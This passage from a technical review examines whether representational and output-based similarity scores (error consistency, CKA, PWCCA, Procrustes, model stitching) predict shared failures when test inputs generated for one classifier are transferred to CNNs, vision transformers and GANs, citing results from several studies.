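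Suppose A and B each answer "dog" on 50% of their 50 shared errors, "deer" on 30% and "frog" on 20%. Chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If their labels match on 35 of the 50 images, misclassification agreement is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52.

Xu and colleagues compare classifiers that give the same wrong label to students who choose the same wrong answer on an exam. The students may share a misunderstanding, but the question may also be ambiguous. Similarly, if nearly every classifier confuses trucks with cars and cats with dogs, wrong labels will often match even between dissimilar models. Matching wrong labels can't be used to measure similarity on GIST's film reviews, because with only two possible labels, any two models that misclassify a review give it the same wrong label.

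### Pixels that ten architectures all get wrong

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tests ten classifiers on a hyperspectral image of farmland, which records 204 bands of light at each pixel instead of three colours. The classifiers assign each pixel one of 16 kinds of land cover. Seven are neural networks, including several CNNs and a transformer. The other three are a linear method, a support vector machine and a random forest. Each had the same number of tuning trials and ran with five seeds.

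Researchers usually choose the training and test pixels of such an image at random. But neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical, and in a random split 48% of the test pixels were next to a training pixel. Some classifiers also read a small patch around each pixel, which may contain training pixels. Faghih and colleagues therefore put training and test pixels in separate blocks with a buffer between them. They kept only pixels whose 5-by-5 patch contained nothing from the buffer or another set, which left 39,191 test pixels. The average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally, was 0.779, compared with 0.926 for a random split with the same amount of training data.

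The ten models' scores ranged from 0.675 to 0.848, but they made many of the same errors. The overlap between two models' errors was 0.471 on average, and 0.537 among the four strongest models, which have very different designs. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30% were missed by seven or more models. With one seed, all ten models missed the same 1,779 pixels, and they missed 1,156 of these with all five seeds.

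Accuracy alone can't explain how often the models make the same errors. If ten models each mislabelled 30% of the pixels independently, the expected number of pixels that all ten missed would be only 0.2 in the whole test set. Faghih and colleagues don't report error consistency, but it can be estimated by assuming that overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number of pixels that either model gets wrong. On that assumption, if two equally accurate models have error rates between 20% and 30% and an overlap of 0.471, each shares about 64% of its errors with the other, and their error consistency is about 0.5.

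On the 1,779 pixels, 83% of the errors were class 8 (untrained grapes) mislabeled as class 15 (an untrained vineyard). With one error this common, two models would give the same wrong label about 70% of the time by chance, so matching wrong labels add little evidence that the models are similar.

Faghih and colleagues conclude that the light from the two classes is too similar for any of the ten architectures to tell them apart. They point out that the patch around a pixel of one class never contains a pixel of the other, so nearby pixels can't be causing the confusion. But all ten models trained on the same blocks of pixels, whatever the seed. If those blocks lacked a kind of grape field that appears in the test blocks, every model might fail on it.

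The support vector machine's results make this plausible. It classifies each pixel from that pixel's light alone, yet it scored 0.967 with a random split and 0.813 with separate blocks. The light therefore seems to be enough to classify most pixels when the training data include similar ones. Repeating the experiment with different blocks would help show whether the classes or the training data cause the shared errors, but in either case very different architectures can share many of them.

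### Difficult inputs or similar models

Different architectures also share errors on photographs. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different ImageNet models, including CNNs, a vision transformer and CLIP. Almost all of the models classified the same 46.0% of the images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. In a separate experiment, they varied one aspect of a ResNet-18 at a time. Error consistency with the original was around 0.7 whether they changed the architecture or only a minor setting.

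When Meding and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that the models agree mostly because of how easy or hard the images are. But part of this drop is automatic, because removing images that two models both get right or both get wrong always lowers their error consistency. With only two models, removing all such images would leave only those on which they disagree.

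Their experiment with people is better evidence that difficulty matters. Participants saw one image that was easy for the networks and one that was hard for them, and correctly picked the easier one 81% of the time. Difficulty is therefore at least partly a property of the images.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimate difficulty with a model from educational testing:

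probability that model j answers item i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ converts the result to a probability. Two models are more alike than expected only if they are right and wrong together more often than this formula predicts. Among 72 language models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, accounting for difficulty removed much of the apparent similarity and sometimes reversed it.

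However, the estimated difficulty of a case depends on which models are used to estimate it. Jo and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed 40 random forests on their own, the forests' errors looked unrelated, because any case that the forests tended to misclassify counted as hard. The forests' similarity became visible only after Jo and colleagues added other kinds of classifier. A study of transfer between VGGs therefore shouldn't estimate difficulty from VGGs alone. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors.

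*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) illustrates why comparisons of shared errors also need to account for accuracy. It compares models' outputs with the answers of probes, which are small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. The probes shared fewer errors than the outputs did, almost entirely because they made fewer errors. Their errors were at least as strongly correlated as the outputs' errors. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the number of shared errors.

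### Results on harder images

Harder images produce more errors to compare, but they can also widen the accuracy gaps between models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six unusual ways, such as rebuilding them from small tiles of other pictures. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, labelled 67.5% of the distorted images correctly, while DenseNet-201 labelled 19.2% correctly. On undistorted ImageNet images, their accuracies differ by only 12.5 percentage points. With the wider gap, their error consistency would be only 0.21 even if DenseNet-201 failed on every distorted image that EVA-G failed on.

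A large CNN with more training data reached 54.8%, so the gap isn't simply between CNNs and transformers. The study's error consistencies of about 0.15 to 0.45 compare models with people, so they don't measure how often CNNs and transformers fail on the same images.

Image difficulty can also change the result. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of 31 models with those of people, using error consistency and misclassification agreement. CNNs' errors resembled people's more than vision transformers' did on mildly distorted images, but less on strongly distorted ones. Similarity on ordinary images may therefore be a poor guide to similarity on generated ones.

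### Decision-variable correlation

Labels don't show how close a decision was. Qian and colleagues therefore compare networks' decisions before they become labels. For each pair of classes, such as cats and dogs, they:

1. Take each network's activations in the last layer before the output and reduce them to 25 numbers per image.
2. Find the direction that best separates the cats from the dogs. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable.
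3. Correlate the two networks' decision variables across the cats, and separately across the dogs.
4. Average the results over all pairs of classes, with a correction for noise.

The score is high if the cats that one network rates as most doglike also get high dog ratings from the other, even if both networks label every cat correctly. A neuron with large activations that doesn't help separate the classes can dominate CKA but should have little effect on this score.

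Among 43 ImageNet models, pairs with the same basic design, such as two ResNets, were substantially more similar than other pairs. Training also affected similarity. Nine networks trained on adversarial examples had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another despite their different architectures, and were much less similar to ordinary networks.

Error consistency between ordinary networks averaged only 0.23 on the same images. Earlier work cited by Meding and colleagues had found 0.48 to 0.67 between CNNs on other unusual images. Qian and colleagues attribute those high values largely to researchers combining ImageNet's 1,000 labels into a few broad ones, which made the networks favour the same answers. For a tester, though, a shared tendency to answer "dog" is a real cause of shared failures. Decision-variable correlation can miss this tendency because it finds its own dividing direction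 instead of using the network's classifier head.

### What a transfer study should report

To show that similarity predicts transfer, a study needs to count the failures beyond those one would expect from accuracy and difficulty. A simple way is to run the same generated inputs on comparison models:

excess transfer = share of A's failures that also fail on B − average share that fail on the comparison models

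Suppose a generator makes 100 inputs that classifier A gets wrong, and classifier B fails on 40 of them. Comparison models help show how many of B's failures come from inputs that are hard for most models. These models should be about as accurate as B on ordinary inputs, come from several families and not closely resemble A. If they fail on 35 of the inputs on average, B's excess is only 5 points, and most of the transfer probably comes from hard inputs. If they fail on 10, the excess is 30 points, and similarity between A and B becomes a more likely explanation. Inputs that are hard for every model are still useful to a tester if B gets them wrong, but they aren't evidence that a similarity score predicted the failures.

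The result depends on which comparison models the study uses, so it should list them and report whether they were trained on the same data as A and B. It should also exclude starting images that B already mislabels, and have people check whether the generated images still match their labels. Several copies of one architecture shouldn't count as independent comparisons.

Studies should also report how well error consistency on ordinary images predicts transfer. Measuring it takes little computation and requires only the models' predicted labels and the correct ones. Godinot and colleagues found that shared errors on ordinary images identified some copied models better than ModelDiff's generated images did, so more complicated similarity scores should have to outperform this simple one.

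## Whether similarity scores hold up across CNNs, transformers and GANs

A similarity score can help predict shared failures only if networks that score as similar also behave alike. Several studies have tested this, mostly on networks with the same architecture, where researchers know more about which networks should be similar. Even for these networks, different scores often disagree. Comparing a CNN with a transformer is harder because researchers must also choose which layers to compare, and some scores aren't defined for GANs.

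### Whether the scores track behaviour

Ding and colleagues argue that a good similarity score should change when a network loses an ability and stay nearly the same when it doesn't. They first ran two simple checks on PWCCA, CKA and the normalised Procrustes distance, using BERT.

The first check compared BERT models trained from different seeds. These models make similar predictions on ordinary data, so layer 7 in one should be closer to layer 7 in the other than to distant layers of its own network. PWCCA failed because layer 7 was closer to every other layer in its own network than to layer 7 in the other. CKA passed when the layers compared within a network were about three apart, and Procrustes passed when they were four or five apart.

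For the second check, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to judge a sentence's sentiment from what was left. They counted a change as detectable once the score exceeded its typical difference between two training seeds. With nothing deleted, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

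| Score | Directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected a change. CKA gives most weight to the strongest directions, so it can miss the loss of many weaker ones that matter for the task.

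Ding and colleagues then collected sets of 70 to 140 networks or layers and took the most accurate member of each set as a reference. For each similarity score, they checked whether members less similar to the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between dissimilarity and accuracy difference.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
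|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| BERT's seed and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Both of BERT's seeds | Antonyms | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Both of BERT's seeds | Numbers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-14's seed | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

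The last four rows are closest to a tester's situation, because the scores come from ordinary data and the accuracies from unusual data. All three scores partly predicted BERT's accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs, which ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They barely predicted accuracy on the distorted images, which included noise and contrast changes much like those a fuzzer makes. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in the harder cases for the scores to track it.

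These tests concern how many inputs a network gets wrong, not which ones, so a similarity score could still predict shared failures despite the low correlations. But the low correlations suggest that the scores can't reliably rank copies of one architecture that differ only in their seeds. If so, any useful ranking in GIST would come mainly from differences between the four source architectures.

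### Models with a known answer

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 representational scores on 14 architectures and seven datasets in *ReSi*. For three of the six tests, the researchers trained groups of models differently so that they knew which models should be similar. One test varied the share of random labels, and another varied the amount of augmentation (altering the training inputs). The third added a marker to each training input and varied how often it revealed the input's label, so the groups relied on the marker to different degrees.

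The remaining tests needed no such groups. Two checked whether the scores tracked differences in accuracy or outputs between models that differed only in their seeds, and one checked whether layers further apart in a network had lower similarity.

The table shows some of the results for three of GIST's scores and for Jaccard similarity. To compute Jaccard similarity for an input, one lists the inputs whose activations are most similar to its own in each network, then divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The rows for outputs and layers give rank correlations. The other rows show how well each score separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

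| Test | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet18, photographs** | | | | |
| Differences in outputs | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Label markers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **BERT, film reviews** | | | | |
| Differences in outputs | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
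| Random labels | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Label markers | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

All four scores identified which ResNets relied on the markers, but none did this well for BERT. On the test of output differences, which matters most for shared failures, the best of the four reached only 0.36 for ResNet18. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best for images. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one should choose a score to suit the task, which is also the purpose of GIST's offline phase.

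PWCCA's negative correlation for BERT probably arises because the validation set of film reviews has only 872 sentences, while BERT's last layer has 768 neurons. After centring, two sets of 768 independent columns must share at least 768 + 768 − 871 = 665 directions, so at least 665 of the 768 correlations equal 1, whatever the models have learned. GIST compared its text classifiers on 8,530 reviews, so this result is little evidence about how PWCCA performs there.

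Small details of the calculation matter too. Two versions of the Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale each network's activations to the same overall size. In the random-label test for BERT, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86.

ReSi's tests of accuracy and outputs compare only models with the same architecture, and all its tests except the layer test use only the last layer. A similarity score could therefore do well on ReSi and still fail to predict how differently a CNN and a transformer behave.

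### Changing CKA without changing the outputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to CKA when some inputs' activations move away from the rest. They compared a set of activations with a copy in which one group had moved, and proved that as the distance grows, the similarity approaches

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D

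Here ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group, m is that group's average activation before the move, and x stands for the activations of a single input. D is the effective number of dimensions, which is small if most of the variation lies along a few directions.

Suppose a network separates ten classes of equal size perfectly, with every image in a class at the same point and all ten points equally far apart. If one class moves far away, ρ is 0.1, the middle factor is 1 and D is 9. CKA drops from 1 to 1/9 × 1 × 3, or a third, although the classes are as easy to separate as before. If the images in each class are more spread out, CKA drops further.

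Davari and colleagues took a small CNN's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and moved those of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly zero, yet one linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly from either set. Moving the activations of a single image had a similar effect, but they had to be moved much farther.

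They also retrained the CNN to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They made the layers all score as similar or all score as different, and in one case made the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. The original network's accuracy was 85.9%, and the retrained networks' accuracies were between 85.3% and 85.7%. In one of these networks, the retraining had moved part of one class away from the other images, much as in the proof.

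High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained CNN had fairly high CKA with the early layers of an untrained CNN and of one trained on random labels, although the three networks' filters looked very different and were not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA, since ordinary training may rarely produce such changes. They advise the most caution when a model's training history is unknown, as with many downloaded models, and recommend using several scores. A score based on neighbours should be a useful second check, because most images keep the same neighbours when a whole class moves.

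### Stitching models that have learned different things

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combined network works. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that it can work even when the two networks have learned entirely different things, so stitching is not necessarily a safer measure of similarity.

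Researchers trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise background colours. On images where each digit always had the same background colour, a network stitched together from the two was more accurate than the digit network alone. If a test generator changed the background, the colour network would fail and the digit network might not, even though the stitching result would usually be interpreted as showing that the two networks are compatible.

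Smith and colleagues also tested two networks with nothing in common. They used a stitching layer to connect a network trained only on plain patches of colour to one trained on grey digits, and trained the layer so that each colour would be labelled as a particular digit. The combined network gave the intended label to 100% of the patches, while the digit network labelled 99% of digits correctly.

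Larger networks gave similar results. Smith and colleagues fed clusters of random numbers through a stitching layer into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, which sorted them with 100% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 76% on photographs. They also fed photographs into a network whose last layer came from a birdsong classifier. It sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong classifier's 78% on birdsong.

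They think stitching works in these cases because each class forms a tight cluster, and a linear layer can map each cluster to any label, whatever property of the input produced it. Accuracy fell when they spread the random clusters out. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since the networks may be incompatible or training may not have found a good stitching layer.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this problem to ordinary stitching not accounting for which input changes each network is invariant to, and adds a second compatibility requirement that does. Testers also need this information, because a generated input that makes one network fail won't make another fail if the other is invariant to the change.

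### Which layers correspond

GIST compares the last layer before each classifier head, which works for two CNNs or two text transformers. The right comparison is less clear when one network averages its features over the image and the other uses a special token.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare every layer of several ResNets with every layer of several vision transformers. They trained most of the models on JFT-300M, a very large image dataset. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's final layers were less similar to any ResNet layer.

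One reason is that a transformer can combine distant parts of an image from its first layer on. Raghu and colleagues grouped the attention heads in the first block by the distance between the patches they combined. Heads that combined nearby patches produced activations most like those in a ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily as the distance increased.

These results are a problem for scores that match layers by relative depth, such as the Diagonal Box Similarity that Klause and Bunzel used for CNNs. Activations halfway through the transformer resemble those near the end of a ResNet, so a score that compares the two networks' middle layers would understate their similarity. Which layers match also depends on the training data. According to *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023), a vision transformer trained on little data can need more layers to reach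 activations like a ResNet's.

Comparing only the last layers still requires choosing which part of a vision transformer's output to compare. Many vision transformers add a token called [CLS] to the image patches, and the classification head uses only that token. One could compare the [CLS] token or average the patches, as a ResNet does, though the head doesn't use the patches. Raghu and colleagues think the final layers mainly process the [CLS] token, which could explain why those layers resemble no ResNet layer.

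They found that the patches at the end of such a transformer still mostly describe their own part of the image, and that a probe trained on a single patch classifies images poorly. When they trained a transformer to average its patches instead, a single patch in the last layer worked about as well as all of them together.

The most defensible comparison is therefore between the activations that each classification head takes as input, which are the [CLS] token in one network and the averaged features in the other. These activations play the same role in both networks, but the score may still reflect how each network combines information as well as what it has learned. Two vision transformers can also differ in how they combine information, so the problem isn't limited to comparisons between architecture families. A study could check how much this matters by reporting scores for both the [CLS]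 token and the averaged patches.

Searching for the most similar pair of layers doesn't solve the problem. Balogh and Jelasity tested whether similarity scores could be used to find the matching layer in a second network that differed only in its seed. CKA succeeded 96% of the time for ResNet-18 but only 35% for a small vision transformer. PWCCA succeeded 12.5% and 8.3% of the time, the rates expected from random guessing among ResNet-18's 8 blocks and the transformer's 12. CKA's lower success rate on the transformer may partly reflect the architecture, since Raghu and colleagues found that a vision transformer's layers resemble one another much more than a ResNet's do.

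### Width, depth and the choice of inputs

Networks from different families often have layers of different widths, and this alone can change their similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two unrelated sets of activations have a CKA above zero, and that it rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For random activations that vary equally in all directions, the value is roughly

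CKA of unrelated activations ≈ √[d₁/(n + d₁) · d₂/(n + d₂)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of neurons and n is the number of inputs. Suppose the target has 768 neurons and the tester uses 1,000 images. An unrelated source would score about 0.38 if it had 512 neurons and 0.54 if it had 2,048, so the wider network would look more similar for no good reason. With 50,000 images, the values would be only about 0.01 and 0.02. GIST used that many images, so width probably had little effect on its CKA scores.

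*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version of CKA that removes this dependence on width. Raghu and colleagues used a correction of this kind. The Procrustes distance has a similar problem, but scores based on nearest neighbours are much less affected. Two unrelated networks of any width share about 1% of an input's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

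When researchers report the highest similarity score among all pairs of layers, deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck because they have more pairs. A 12-layer network has 240 possible pairs with a 20-layer network and 1,200 with a 100-layer one.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the rows in one network's table of activations, so that matching rows in the two networks' tables no longer describe the same image. They repeat this many times and set a score to zero unless it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When they report the highest score among many pairs of layers, they repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Earlier work had found that larger vision and language models have more similar activations. With this correction, most of that trend disappeared for CKA, but agreement between neighbours remained.

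The correction has limited value for predicting transfer. Two classifiers that have learned the same labels will almost always score as more similar than shuffled data would, so judging whether they are unusually similar still requires comparison models.

Similarity scores also depend on the images used to compute them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarity on one dataset carries over to another depends more on what the models were trained to do than on their architecture. In that study, CKA became stable with about 10,000 ImageNet photographs. One could compute CKA on generated images instead, but this requires running the target model on them, which already reveals which ones it gets wrong.

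### Comparisons that involve a GAN

In GIST and the other testing studies, a GAN generates the inputs and a classifier is tested on them. Comparing a GAN with a classifier is a separate problem, and the similarity scores available depend on whether one uses the GAN's generator or its discriminator.

A GAN's generator assigns no labels, so the accuracy difference, disagreement and J-divergence are undefined. The representational scores are also difficult to apply. Klabunde and colleagues specify in their survey that both networks must receive the same inputs, but a generator takes latent vectors and a classifier takes images.

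CKA can compare a generator with a classifier, but only on images that the generator can produce. For each image, the generator's activations while making it and the classifier's activations while processing it go in the same row of their respective matrices. The layers also run in opposite directions, since the generator's last layers and the classifier's first layers are the ones close to the pixels.

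Using a real photograph would require inverting the generator, which means searching for the latent vector whose image is closest to the photograph. The match is rarely exact, so the two networks would process slightly different images, and a poor inversion could be mistaken for a difference between them.

Two generators are no easier to compare. If they were trained from different seeds, the same latent vector may produce a cat in one and a lorry in the other, so the rows don't match even if both have learned to make the same kinds of image.

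The type of layer may also affect the score. Many generators enlarge images with deconvolutional layers, which work roughly like convolutions in reverse. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between convolutional and deconvolutional layers, and for those comparisons it discusses only how the score varies, not how high it is.

A GAN's discriminator takes an image as input, so one can compare its activations with a classifier's on the same images. But the discriminator fails when it accepts a generated image as real, an error that an animal classifier cannot make. High CKA would mean that the two networks group images similarly, but not that they would mislabel the same ones. The output-based scores apply only if the discriminator also predicts the classifier's labels, as some GAN discriminators do.

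Stitching is unlikely to help measure similarity between generative models. Smith and colleagues also connected the half of one autoencoder that compresses pictures of clothing to the half of another that rebuilds handwritten digits. The combination turned clothes into recognisable digits, even though the two halves were trained on different images.

A diffusion model is easier to compare by its outputs than by its activations, because one can turn it into a classifier. One adds noise to an image, has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. One can then measure disagreement and error consistency as for any other classifier. The activations change with the amount of noise and the label being tried, so each image has many possible rows of activations instead of one.

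The table shows what each score can say about a pair of networks, assuming that a discriminator predicts only whether an image is real.

| Score | Two classifiers from one family | CNN and vision transformer | Classifier and discriminator | Classifier and generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | Shared directions, if inputs far outnumber neurons | Same, but only for the chosen layers | Shared directions, not shared errors | Only for generated or inverted images |
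| CKA | Similar grouping of inputs, mainly along strong directions | Same, but depends on layers and width | Similar grouping, not shared errors | Only for generated or inverted images, and may be too low |
| Procrustes | Fit after rotation | Same, but depends on layers and width | Fit after rotation, not shared errors | Only for generated or inverted images |
| Accuracy difference | Gap in error rates, not which inputs fail | Same | Undefined | Undefined |
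| Disagreement | How often labels differ, not which is right | Same | Undefined | Undefined |
| J-divergence | Difference in probabilities, not which is right | Same | Undefined | Undefined |
| Stitching | Whether one network can use the other's activations, not whether they rely on the same features | Same, but also has to convert between grids and patches | Little, since the tasks differ | Little, since unrelated networks can also be stitched |
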